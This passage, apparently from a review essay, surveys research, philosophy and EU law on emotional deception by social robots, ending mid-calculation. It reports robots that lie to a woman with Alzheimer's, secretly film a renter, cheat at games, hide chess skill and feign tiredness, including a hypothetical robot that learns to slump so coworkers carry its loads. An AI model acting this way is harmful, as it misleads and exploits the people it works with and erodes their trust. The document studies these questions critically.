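In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) studied how older people without dementia respond to the robot Pepper. The participants were 14 residents of two retirement villages, aged 61 to 90. Over four weeks, each resident had eight short sessions in which Pepper taught them about the wonders of the ancient and modern world. An experimenter controlled the timing of the robot's scripted speech.

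Ten of the 14 participants met an emotive Pepper robot in four sessions and a neutral one in four others, with the order varied. The remaining four participants met only the neutral version. To express happiness, the emotive version spoke faster and at a higher pitch, lifted its chin and made larger arm movements. It did the opposite to express sadness.

The researchers defined emotional deception as a false impression that arises when a robot displays emotions, and measured it indirectly. If people rated an emotive robot as more intelligent or more of a social being, its display might have misled them. To measure attachment, the researchers adapted a questionnaire about people's bonds with products they own.

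People who met both versions rated Pepper's social presence, the sense that it was a social being, higher than those who met only the neutral one (*p* = 0.046). This was the only significant difference between the groups in the main analysis, which covered 13 qualities. If the robot's behaviour had no effect and the ratings were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be

$$1 - 0.95^{13} \approx 0.49$$

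This figure is only a rough guide because the ratings were probably related, but one barely significant result in 13 is weak evidence. In a more direct test, the ten people's ratings of the emotive and neutral versions did not differ significantly on any quality, including trust.

Social presence is also a poor measure of belief. One statement on the questionnaire was "I can imagine the robot to be a living creature", and people can imagine this without believing it.

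Most people's attachment was low or moderate, and it did not grow over time. Two people were highly attached from the first measurement onwards, and both had met the emotive version of Pepper. Highly attached people rated their trust in the robot at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.75 among those with little attachment. The difference was statistically significant, but the statistics imply 24 observations from 14 people, so the analysis apparently counted some people twice. The analysis also cannot show whether attachment raised trust or trust led to attachment.

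In a final interview, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three people said yes, and all three found it acceptable because a robot without emotion would have been too much like a machine. The question could not reliably identify people who had been fooled, because anyone who fully believed in Pepper's feelings would have had no reason to call them deceptive.

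In a follow-up study, *A New Perspective on Robot Ethics*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2021) looked for evidence beyond questionnaires. On video, people often reacted to the lesson rather than to Pepper's manner, for instance laughing at their own wrong guesses about the length of the Great Wall of China. Changes in people's voices followed no consistent pattern, heart-rate variability did not differ between the two versions, and the skin-conductance readings were unusable. The researchers concluded that adequate tools for measuring such ethical effects do not yet exist.

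The researchers had deliberately kept Pepper's emotional displays mild, so a robot that wept or pleaded might have had more effect. They also excluded two people with low scores on a cognitive test, so the results may not apply to people with dementia. Participants had trouble understanding Pepper's speech, a problem unrelated to emotion, and blamed themselves instead of the robot.

### A robot that did not want to go into the closet

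Older children can explain in detail what they think a robot is. For *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) recruited 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that an operator controlled remotely. Robovie showed the child an aquarium, asked for a hug and played a guessing game.

An experimenter then interrupted the game and ordered Robovie into a closet. The robot objected that this was unfair, said the experimenter had hurt its feelings, and finally said it was scared of being alone in the dark. Another experimenter then interviewed the child for 50 minutes. In the later experiment with adults, NAO made a plea similar to Robovie's.

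| Children who said that | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie had feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie could be sad | 70% | 73% | 46% |
| They could trust it with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| It could be their friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| Putting it in the closet was not all right | 57% | 70% | 37% |

Of the children, 54% objected to putting Robovie in the closet, while 98% would have objected to putting a person there and none to putting a broom there. Yet only 11% said nobody could sell Robovie. When asked whether it was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no and 38% would not choose either. Most of the children evidently did not mistake the robot for a person, even if they thought it had feelings.

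The children were more clearly mistaken about who was controlling Robovie. Near the end of the interview, the experimenter said that another child thought someone at a nearby computer was controlling the robot. Someone was in fact doing so, but 81% of the children disagreed. Age made no difference to this answer, although the 15-year-olds attributed fewer feelings to the robot.

That mistake affects what it means to trust Robovie with a secret, because a child who told it one would also have been telling the unseen operator.

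The experiment cannot show that the protest made children believe in Robovie's feelings, because every child saw it. Robovie had also told them that it had feelings, so some may have believed what it said.

The children may instead have been pretending. The psychologist Herbert Clark has argued that people treat robots like characters in a play, becoming involved in their lives without mistaking them for real people. Kahn and colleagues reply that the children held to their views through a long interview in which the experimenter sometimes pressed them to explain.

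Severson's 2010 dissertation asked children aged 7 and 10 whether they had to pretend that various things could feel. Children acknowledged pretending about a stuffed dog, but those who attributed social and moral qualities to the robot dinosaur Pleo said they were not pretending. This is good evidence against explaining their views of Pleo as pretence, and it would have been useful to ask the children who met Robovie the same question.

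### What children believe about robots' feelings

*Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, *Cognition*, 2025) compares children with adults. In the first two experiments, 116 children aged 4 to 13 and 156 adults saw illustrated stories about a boy, a robot or a toy bear. Someone pushed the character over in one story and called it a mean name in the other. Participants rated how much this hurt the character and how much it could feel anger, fear, hunger and happiness.

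| Average rating, 0 to 3 | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to feel, according to children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Capacity to feel, according to adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Hurt by the push or insult, according to children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Hurt by the push or insult, according to adults | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Adults mostly denied that the robot could feel, while children rated it between the boy and the bear. Across the whole project, which included 415 children, belief in robots' feelings declined with age. But children also said the toy bear was hurt, so some were probably playing along with the story.

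Children can attribute a mind to a machine that has no face. In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about the NAO robot, the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and the voice assistant Alexa. The children attributed some characteristics of a living agent to all three. Which characteristics they attributed depended on what the device could do, and older children attributed fewer.

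Flanagan and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment in which children aged 5 and 7 attributed more emotion to an autonomous robot dog than to a remote-controlled one. Children who met Robovie might therefore have been less likely to believe it had feelings if they had known that an operator was controlling it.

The decline with age may not extend to systems without bodies. In *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, children of different ages were about equally likely to attribute agency or experience to a virtual "SmartBot". They thought it could make decisions about as well as a person, but was less able to experience things.

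Studies using stories and pictures may also understate what children believe about a robot at home. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025), a paper about what happens to children when a companion robot stops working, cites research on children's belief in unfamiliar beings. Children were more likely to believe in such a being in a real-world setting than in a fantastical one, especially if it came with positive emotions, and a friendly robot at home meets both conditions.

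Believing that a robot has feelings does not necessarily make children trust what it tells them. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed 287 children aged 6 to 9 pictures of NAO robots that differed only in colour. They described one robot as able to think and remember, one as able to feel happiness, sadness and love, and one as able to feel hunger, pain and tiredness. In two of the three experiments, they added a robot that they said could do none of these things.

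In the experiment where researchers also told children what each robot could not do, children rated the robot with emotions nicest, at 2.45 out of 3, and the thinking robot smartest, at 2.28. They rated the robot with bodily feelings smarter than the one with no capacities (1.34 compared with 0.79), although the researchers had said that neither could understand things. Feeling hungry or tired does not indicate intelligence, so the robot's supposed bodily states had raised children's opinion of its competence without good reason. The difference between these two robots' ratings was no longer significant by the age of nine and a half.

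In a further experiment, the thinking robot and the robot with emotions gave different names for an unfamiliar object. Children aged about seven and a half and older tended to believe the thinking robot. Younger children showed no reliable preference, so the other robot's supposed emotions did not reliably raise or lower their trust in it on a question of fact.

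## Do such cues count as deception?

Philosophers disagree about whether deception requires an intention to mislead, a false belief, or neither, and a simple case shows how their views differ. A warehouse robot carries a box across a room, puts it down and plays a recorded sigh. The engineer who programmed it is watching and knows that the sigh plays after every box. A new employee, also watching, believes the robot is tired and carries the next box for it.

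### Deception that nobody intended

For Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, what matters is the effect on the person who ends up with a false belief. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If a robot's appearance or behaviour gives someone a false belief, it deceives that person, whatever its makers intended.
2. Present robots are not alive and have no feelings.
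3. Some robots give people the belief that they have feelings or care about their users.
4. Those robots therefore deceive those people.

The sigh then deceives the employee but not the engineer, and would do so even if the engineer had added it as a joke.

The first premise is the disputed one. Sharkey and Sharkey support it with cases in which nobody intends to deceive. Birds avoid the edible viceroy butterfly because its markings resemble those of the inedible monarch. Some people with dementia take baby dolls for real babies and are even willing to give up their own beds for them, although the manufacturers designed the dolls as children's toys.

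Deception could require that a feature exists because of the impression it gives, even if nobody intended to create a false belief. The butterfly is a better example than the doll, because its markings have lasted by misleading birds, while nothing in the doll's design depends on fooling an adult. A false belief alone is not enough, or a coat stand would deceive anyone who mistook it for a burglar in the dark. A robot's sigh is more like the butterfly's markings, since somebody added it for the impression it makes.

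Sharkey and Sharkey judge deception by its likely effects on individuals and society, and do not think it is always wrong. They worry that people who mistakenly believe a robot cares about them may neglect human friends, and that their families may visit less often because the robot seems to meet the need for company. They also worry that people may mistakenly believe a robot understands the world and leave it in charge of children, although it might not be able to tell a child who wants scissors for a craft project from one who is about to poke them into a toaster.

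These harms are mostly predicted rather than observed. For the effect of robot carers on babies, Sharkey and Sharkey rely on studies of Romanian orphanages and of monkeys raised with artificial mothers, because it would be unethical to run the experiment on babies. In the warehouse, the harm may be no more than a sore back, but the makers would still share responsibility for it if they should have foreseen that someone would take the sigh seriously.

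Sharkey and Sharkey list Sparrow and Sparrow's 2006 article on aged care among the works that find deception in social robotics. They also describe a stricter argument that Robert Sparrow made in 2002, that people have a duty to see the world as it is. Someone who imagines a relationship with a robot violates that duty, so the self-deception is wrong in itself, even if it is comforting, and designers who encourage it act unethically. By this argument, the employee would be at fault for believing the robot was tired, even if the belief did no harm.

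It is hard to fault people with dementia for taking a robot cat for a real one, because they may be unable to fulfill the duty. The argument works better as a criticism of designers, who know what the robot is and choose to obscure it.

### Must the user mistake the robot for a living thing?

Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, define deception more narrowly. As Sharkey and Sharkey describe their position, a robot deceives only if someone intends its design to make people believe it is a real person or animal. The robotic seal Paro can comfort people without anyone intending them to think it is a real seal, so it does not deceive them. On this view, deception is wrong only if the deceiver wants to manipulate someone for the deceiver's own benefit.

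On this view, the sigh deceives neither onlooker, since both know that it comes from a robot. This requirement protects makers of toys and puppets from being unfairly accused of deception. But the employee still wrongly believes that the robot is tired, and carried a box because of that belief. Similarly, most of the children who met Robovie thought that it had feelings, though they did not mistake it for a person. If the requirement were applied strictly, even a robot that shut its eyes and kept filming would not count as deceptive, because the user would still know that it was a robot.

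### If the robot always behaves as though it is tired

Danaher starts from the evidence that anyone could have of another's feelings and reaches the opposite conclusion from Sharkey and Sharkey:

1. Nobody can observe another being's feelings directly, so behaviour is the best evidence of them.
2. If the behaviour is complete and consistent, facts about what the being is made of should not outweigh it.
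3. People are therefore justified in treating a robot's feeling as genuine if its behaviour is complete and consistent.
4. A display of feeling is therefore not deceptive merely because a robot produces it.

Danaher calls this view ethical behaviourism. It is a claim about evidence and leaves open whether a robot really feels anything. Behaviour is complete if the robot does the other things that go with the feeling, and consistent if nothing it does contradicts the display. To support the second premise, Danaher points to people who lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave much like everyone else. Seeing their brain scans would not make anyone dismiss their feelings as fake.

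The warehouse robot fails the test if it sighs and then lifts the next box at the same speed. It would come closer to passing if it slowed down, rested and then worked better. The result does not depend on who is watching, although the employee concluded too much from a single sigh.

The engineer's knowledge is a problem for the second premise. If guests at a funeral learn that a mourner is an actor following a script, they stop treating the tears as evidence of grief, even though the tears look the same. Similarly, a line of code that plays a sigh after every box fully explains the sigh, so the sigh is not evidence of tiredness.

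People with little brain tissue are different, because nobody has found a script behind their behaviour. Danaher's argument may therefore apply to some future robot whose behaviour has no such simple explanation, but it does little to justify a recorded sigh or a breathing animation.

### When concealment becomes betrayal

Danaher judges concealed abilities far more severely, using the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thick and thin relations. Friends and relatives have a thick relation, with a shared history and duties of loyalty, while a buyer and a seller have a thin one and owe each other little beyond the contract. Companies market some robots as companions, and users may come to share a history with them. If such a robot conceals an ability and this harms the user's interests, as secret recording might, Danaher calls the deception a betrayal. The greater good cannot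 excuse a betrayal as easily as it might excuse a breach of a thin relation.

Danaher admits the irony that anyone who accepts this argument must also accept that the robot's friendly displays were not fake, because the robot can betray its user only if their relationship was real. But betrayal may not require a real relationship. A lonely person courted by a fraudster for money can reasonably feel betrayed even though the relationship was never real, because the fraudster invited trust and then exploited it. A company can do the same through a robot whose affection is entirely scripted. Critics who consider simulated emotion fake can therefore still condemn hidden recording as betrayal.

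A robot can also fake and conceal in the same display. The sigh suggests a weakness the robot lacks, and so hides its ability to carry boxes until the battery runs out. In *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI*, Sætra (2020) imagines a companion robot with superhuman chess software that hides its skill by playing slightly worse than its owner and fakes frustration when it loses.

Sætra rejects Danaher's defence of such emotional displays, arguing that they misrepresent what the machine is. According to Esposito, Rossi and Rossi's (2025) systematic review of human-robot interaction (HRI) research, *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, Sætra also objects that people infer hidden states from superficial ones, so deception about superficial states is connected to deception about hidden ones. Danaher could reply that the first can still occur without the second, since painted eyes on a robot without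 a camera need not hide anything.

### Responses that do not need a false belief

Sætra is most interested in people like the engineer, who knows that the sigh is a recording but may still feel some sympathy. Humans evolved to respond to one another's feelings, and Sætra calls social robots parasitic because they exploit these responses.

Sætra calls it full deception when someone believes that the robot is a living being, and partial deception when people know it is a machine but still respond to it emotionally, for instance by hesitating to hurt it. Unlike an audience at a play, they may not be responding willingly, because they are often unaware of the effect. Sætra compares this effect to that of a poster of eyes on a wall, which made people behave more considerately in one study. The employee, who knows that the robot is a machine but consciously believes that it is tired, falls between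 the two categories.

The philosophers Damiano and Dumouchel, whose 2018 article Danaher discusses, also think that people respond to such cues automatically, but they draw the opposite conclusion. In their view, displays of emotion help two parties coordinate without requiring the observer to form any belief about an inner state. If a cue can work without a false belief, people who respond to it are not necessarily deceived.

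The ordinary meaning of "deception" favours Damiano and Dumouchel. *The Shining* frightened the students who watched it while hugging a plush robot, but it did not deceive them. "Partial deception" may therefore be the wrong name for what happens to the engineer. Sætra's worry still applies, whatever the name. If people carry boxes for a sighing robot even when they know the sighs are simulated, telling everyone the truth about robots will not fully protect them from the people who design such cues.

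### Magic shows and plays

In *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2017) compares the illusions of information technology with stage magic. A magic trick needs a magician, props and an audience that takes part, and the audience can enjoy the trick while trying to work out how it is done. Coeckelbergh argues that designers, users and machines likewise create a robot's apparent life together, so describing one party as deceiving another is too simple.

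This describes the engineer well, and perhaps visitors to a robot show. Sharkey and Sharkey reply that it is less likely to describe young children, older people with cognitive limitations, or audiences who know little about robots. The employee is in a similar position, having come to work rather than to see a performance. Shared participation also does not settle who is responsible, since a confidence trick needs the victim to play a part even though only the trickster knows what is going on.

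Herbert Clark's comparison of robots with characters in a play, which he and Kerstin Fischer developed in a 2023 article, supports a similar conclusion. If people treat a social robot as a depiction of a social agent, "The robot is tired" can be true of the character even though it is false of the machine, and someone who says it need not be mistaken.

Whether people treat robots as depictions is a psychological question, and the answer may vary between people. The engineer can understand the robot's sigh as part of a depiction. If the employee sincerely believes the robot is tired, they have confused the character with the machine. Lifting the box doesn't prove that they believe this, since people also play along with depictions. But the employee lifted a real box, whereas a theatregoer who sees an actor struggle with a heavy trunk doesn't climb onto the stage to help.

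| View | Does the sigh deceive the engineer? | Does it deceive the employee? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and Sharkey | No | Yes | The employee learns that the sigh is a recording |
| Sorell and Draper | No | No | Someone designs the robot to pass for a living person |
| Danaher | Only if the robot's other behaviour contradicts the sigh | The same | The robot slows down, rests and recovers |
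| Sætra | Partially, if the engineer feels sympathy | Yes | The engineer feels nothing |
| Coeckelbergh | No, the engineer helps to create the illusion | "Deception" is too simple a description | The employee knows that it is a performance |
| Clark and Fischer | No | Only if the employee takes the character's tiredness for the machine's | The employee is playing along |

Danaher suggests asking whose purposes the display serves, which is useful whichever view is right. The question is named after *Cyrano de Bergerac*, the play in which Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano wrote for him. The sigh serves coworkers if it warns them that a motor is close to overheating, but it serves the manager at their expense if the manager added it to get them to do some of the robot's work.

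### How the public judged three deceptive robots

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* tested Danaher's three categories on people recruited online, giving each person one story at random.

The story about superficial state deception closely resembles the warehouse case. Researchers place a robot in a home goods store to study relationships between workers. The robot cannot have feelings, but it makes the kind of conversation most likely to create bonds. While carrying a large couch with a worker called Anita, it says it will be "really sore tomorrow" and that they do not get paid enough. Concerned, Anita tells it to stop and asks another worker to help her instead.

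In the story about external state deception, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks a care robot when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, and the robot tells her he will be back soon. In the story about hidden state deception, a robot housekeeper secretly films Alex, who is renting a holiday home.

| Story | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not sure |
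|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compassionate lie | 62.4 | +22.7 | 55% | 22% | 22% |
| Claim to be sore | 60.4 | −39.3 | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| Secret recording | 78.3 | −74.6 | 73% | 7% | 20% |

(The percentages come from counts that add up to 496 people, two fewer than the reported sample.)

People rated the lie and the claim of soreness as about equally deceptive, yet approval of the two differed by 62 points. They evidently did not condemn a robot simply because they thought it was deceptive. This fits Sharkey and Sharkey's view that deception can be harmless or even helpful, and counts against any simple rule that more deceptive displays are worse.

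The researchers predicted that more people would be unsure about the robot that simulated soreness than about the others, because philosophers disagree about such cases. That did not happen, and they suggest that superficial state deception may divide the public less than it divides academics. But the number of unsure people is a poor measure of division, because people who are sure can still disagree with each other. In this case, 22% said the robot was not deceptive and 55% said it was.

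The researchers also asked people how they would justify what the robot did. For the lie to Maria, 98 of 169 people gave a common justification, with 64 saying it prevented harm and 34 saying it spared her feelings. Only ten said nothing could justify it. For the claim of soreness, 45 of 166 gave a common justification, and 44 of them said the robot was trying to bond with its coworkers. Another 38 said the claim was unjustifiable. For the recording, 38 of 161 gave a common justification, mostly protection against crime, since the story mentioned local robberies, while 58 said nothing could justify it.

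Participants also said whether anyone in the story besides the robot had been deceptive. This is close to asking whom they blamed, though someone can be to blame without deceiving anyone. About 80% of those who read about the recording named someone else, usually the owner or manager of the house. About three-quarters of those who read the other two stories named nobody else.

For the sore robot, 21 people named its programmer or creator and 17 named Anita or other coworkers. Four named the store's management, and only one named the researchers, although the story said they had brought the robot into the store to see how workers would react. Many people said the robot was just following its program, and 62% of those who said so about the sore robot did not think anyone else had been deceptive. A company might therefore escape criticism for a display it chose, because people disapprove of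 the machine instead.

### Why the three stories are hard to compare

The stories differ in more than the kind of deception. One is set in a patient's home, one in a shop and one in a holiday rental. The lie is meant to spare Maria pain, the claim of soreness leaves another worker to lift a couch, and the recording invades Alex's privacy. Approval may have depended on these stakes rather than on Danaher's categories. People might have minded the robot's complaint much less if Anita had laughed and carried on. They might also have disapproved of a lie about the outside world if it had tricked Maria into buying something.

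The researchers acknowledge that each type of deception appeared in only one story and suggest writing several versions from the same template. For example, the same shop robot could claim to be sore in one version, hide a camera in another and lie about a delivery in a third, with the same harm to the same worker each time.

It is also somewhat unclear what people were rating. When asked which behaviour they had in mind, 72% of those who read about the sore robot clearly identified its expressions of pain. The figures were about 64% for the lie and 60% for the recording. Some of the others may have been rating something else, such as the decision to put a robot in a shop at all.

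Everyone who read Anita's story knew the robot could not have feelings, because the story said so. They were in the engineer's position, judging a display that had apparently worked on someone else. Their ratings do not show how Anita would have felt if she had learned the truth, or whether she would have trusted the robot afterwards.

People who interact with an expressive robot themselves can be more tolerant of its cues. Esposito and colleagues describe two studies from 2021, with 92 and 121 people, in which a robot encouraged exercise. One version expressed pleasure and excitement about working with the person, another claimed to share their preferences about exercise, and a third made no social conversation. Most people judged the robot not deceptive, or deceptive but acceptable. Those who judged it not deceptive often said this was because it was a machine. People did more voluntary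 repetitions with the sociable versions and rated them as more expert and trustworthy.

In a 2016 experiment with 34 people, whose average age was 69, a robot made happy gestures of surprise even at wrong answers. This eased the mental load of the task but did not improve performance. Participants found it hard to say whether robots may, in general, deceive people to help them. They were slightly more accepting of such deception in specific settings, such as medicine or search and rescue.

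### What happens when people find out

The review by Esposito and colleagues covers 16 studies, published between 2010 and 2023, in which robots deceived people on purpose. The studies involved 2,663 people, but 1,565 of them took part in a single study. The studies used such different measures that the reviewers did not combine the results statistically, and they rate the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate.

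People usually trust a robot less when they discover that it has told them something false. In a 2023 experiment by Rogers, Webber and Howard, a robot assistant lied about police during a simulated drive. Twenty people took part in person and 341 online. Once participants learned of the lie, they trusted the robot less, whichever apology it gave.

The review is unclear about which apology worked best online. According to its text, an apology that did not admit the lie left trust lower than the others did. Its table of findings instead suggests that the change in trust was lower, which could mean that trust fell less. People who hear only "sorry" may assume that the robot made an honest mistake. If that protected trust, designers would have a reason to avoid admitting the lie.

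A 2010 experiment shows how easily people can take a false statement for a mistake. A robot played rock-paper-scissors with 73 university students and sometimes cheated. When it changed its gesture after seeing the student's, the students usually thought it was deliberately trying to win. When it announced the wrong result, they more often blamed a fault in its design or programming. Both kinds of cheating made the game more engaging, but students judged the robot's character more harshly when it changed its gesture.

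The same false signal can therefore damage different kinds of trust. People who think the robot made a mistake have reason to doubt its competence, while those who think it cheated have reason to doubt its goodwill or its makers'. In a 2017 experiment, a robot denied its own error and blamed its human partner. The 14 participants then gave it fewer tokens in a trust game and rated it less trustworthy, friendly, kind and responsible, but not significantly less intelligent.

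The order in which people encounter honest and deceptive behavior also matters. In 2011, 24 students played a game in which a robot announced who had hit a target first. In its deceptive mode, the robot awarded close rounds to whichever player had lost most often. Trust fell when students played the honest mode first and rose when they played the deceptive mode first. Students were still willing to play again after the researchers revealed the trick, but it had done them little harm, and the sample was too small to rule out a moderate drop in enthusiasm.

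The experiment closest to the case of the sighing robot is a 2010 study of 20 people, in which a robot at first moved more slowly than it could, then suddenly sped up. Participants felt outwitted and found its movement less predictable. An employee might feel the same on seeing the supposedly tired robot race through a stack of boxes at the end of the shift. But the study did not measure trust, and no participant had shown sympathy for the slow robot or done any work for it.

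None of the reviewed experiments tested how trust changes when people discover that a bodily display, such as breathing or a sigh, was simulated. The driving experiment included an emotional apology for a deception, which was itself deceptive because the robot claimed a feeling it lacked. In the largest study, people blamed a robot less for a decision when it explained the decision in terms of mental states such as wants.

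In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito, Rossi and colleagues propose that robots which deceive people for their own good should reveal the deception through signs that look involuntary, such as fidgeting or extra blinking. They hope this would make the robots more transparent and limit the loss of trust. But the signs would be simulated too, since a robot does not fidget from nerves. They would also be hard to read, because most cues to human lying are unreliable, as the same paper reports. A user might easily miss the warning or suspect an honest robot that moved in a similar way.

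The warehouse case could be tested in an experiment. A robot would sigh after carrying each box, and the researchers would record who took over some of its work. They would then tell a random half of these helpers that the sigh was a recording, and tell the rest a neutral fact about the robot, such as its weight. Afterwards, all the helpers would rate the robot's competence, its goodwill and the honesty of the company that made it, and have another chance to help. If those who had learned about the recording lost trust in the company but kept carrying boxes, the result would support Sætra's claim that a cue can work even on people who know it is simulated.

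## What do laws and standards require?

Most rules written specifically for robots are voluntary. The binding laws cover artificial intelligence in general, and they apply to a robot's simulated cues only if the robot meets their definitions, which do not mention breathing, sighs or tears.

### Voluntary guidance for robot makers

In 2010, experts convened by two British research councils drew up five principles for people who design, build and use robots. Under the fourth, designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and should keep a robot's machine nature transparent. History of Information's *Ethical principles for Designers, Builders and Users of Robots* reproduces a version of this principle that warns against exploiting such users by evoking an emotional response or dependency.

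A simulated cue can break only part of this principle. A robot cat's breathing may deceive someone with dementia without exploiting them. A manager who adds a sigh to a warehouse robot to get unpaid work from staff exploits them, but they are not obviously vulnerable. In any case, *Principles of robotics*, which sets out the five rules with commentary, presents them as a contribution to debate and not as "hard-and-fast laws", and nobody checks whether companies follow them.

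British Standard BS 8611 treats deception much like a physical hazard. Designers identify a robot's ethical hazards, then eliminate or reduce the risk from each. The current edition includes psychological and social hazards, according to BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023). The first edition, from 2016, listed robot deception and robot addiction among the hazards, according to a press report preserved in News Sniffer's *Do no harm, don't discriminate*.

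Under this approach, a robot's feigned slump is a risk to assess, and a company could decide that the risk is acceptable. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* offers guidance for a robot's whole life cycle, according to its scope clause. Companies are free to ignore this guidance, but a hospital could hold a supplier to the standard by writing it into a contract.

The engineering association IEEE has standards that apply more directly to simulated cues. One of them, IEEE 7001 from 2021, defines testable levels of transparency for several groups, including users and accident investigators. At one of the levels for users, a robot must be able to explain its latest action when asked. A coworker could then ask why a robot had slumped and learn whether the battery or a timer caused it. But IEEE does not require companies to reach that level.

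IEEE 7014, the *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024), gives guidance on developing, deploying and retiring systems that imitate aspects of human empathy. Its working group includes systems that simulate "affective states, such as emotions and cognitive states" in the standard's scope, and wants to protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation. Simulated sadness clearly falls within that scope, but simulated breathing probably does only when it suggests a feeling such as calm or fear, because breathing is a bodily process.

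An extension, IEEE 7014.1, concerns general-purpose AI products marketed as companions or partners. IEEE (2026) approved it in February 2026 and published it in June. A talking companion robot built on a general-purpose model could fall under it, but this standard is voluntary too.

### When the EU prohibits a deceptive display

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its outright prohibitions are in Article 5. They took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2025. About a year after the prohibitions took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had yet announced any action under them.

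Article 5(1)(a) concerns harmful manipulation and deception. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, divides it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
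4. The resulting behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act applies to a warehouse robot that sighs after every box only if the robot is an AI system, which roughly means that it infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. A motor that moves a plush robot's ribs at a fixed rate does not meet this definition. A warehouse robot that uses learned software to find its way probably does, although its maker could argue that the software is unrelated to the sigh.

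The second condition is easier to meet. According to the Commission, deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information that has the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing them in a way that undermines their autonomy. If a robot learned by trial and error that coworkers took over its boxes whenever it slumped, and so slumped more often, the slump could count as a deceptive technique even if nobody had intended to deceive. The Commission is closer here to Sharkey and Sharkey, who judge deception by its effect, than to Sorell and Draper, who require an intention.

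The last two conditions exclude most simulated cues. The influence on behaviour must be substantial and the harm must be significant. *Recital 29*, in the preamble to the Act, describes significant harm as a sufficiently important adverse effect on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. Carrying extra boxes for an afternoon would hardly qualify. A serious spinal injury might, if staff were reasonably likely to lift loads too heavy for them. The European Commission also wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, because the fines are the highest in the Act, at up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

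Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if they use no deceptive technique. Again, the ban applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. If a companion robot wept whenever an owner with dementia tried to cancel an expensive subscription, and the owner lost much of their savings, the company might have broken both provisions. A robot cat that the same person sometimes took for a real one would probably break neither, since a mistaken belief is not in itself significant harm.

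Sætra worried that people respond to social cues even when they know the cues are artificial. Article 5(1)(a) addresses this in extreme cases, because it can cover techniques that people notice but cannot resist. One of the Commission's examples is background sound that increases anxiety and distress until it causes significant harm. The small rise in heart rate among students who held a fast-breathing plush robot is far below that threshold.

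### When people must learn that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies whether or not anyone is harmed. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Under Article 50(1), companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI.

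The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots, collaborative robots and robotic companion pets as examples of robots the obligations can cover, and exclude traditional industrial robots that work in closed settings. One purpose of the notice is to help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust.

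A provider need not give notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are interacting with an AI. This is more likely for a robot with visible mechanical parts than for one that closely resembles a living thing. The Commission gives a lifelike robotic pet as an example of where the exception does not apply. The maker of a metal arm on wheels that only trained warehouse staff use has a much better claim to the exception, so an employee who hears the arm sigh might never receive a notice.

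One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but a sentence in the terms and conditions is not sufficient for any user. The Commission expects periodic reminders when a system interacts with children, older people or people with disabilities, or when users may become emotionally attached to it. For a person who forgets within days that a robotic cat is a robot, these reminders could matter more than the first notice. The system must also disclose what it is when someone asks or seems likely to be confused.

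Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. The Commission's guidelines on the article are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what it means.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in certain products that EU safety law already regulates. Robots in either group do not yet have to meet them.

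### Why the notice leaves a false display untouched

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. The warehouse employee already knows that the robot is a machine, but mistakenly thinks it is close to its limit. The notice would not correct that mistake, because machines do have limits, such as when batteries run down or motors overheat.

An invented example shows why the notice cannot help. Suppose the employee thinks there is a 10% chance that the robot's battery is nearly empty, and takes a slump to be nine times likelier with a nearly empty battery than with a fuller one. After a slump, the odds are

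$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 9 = 1$$

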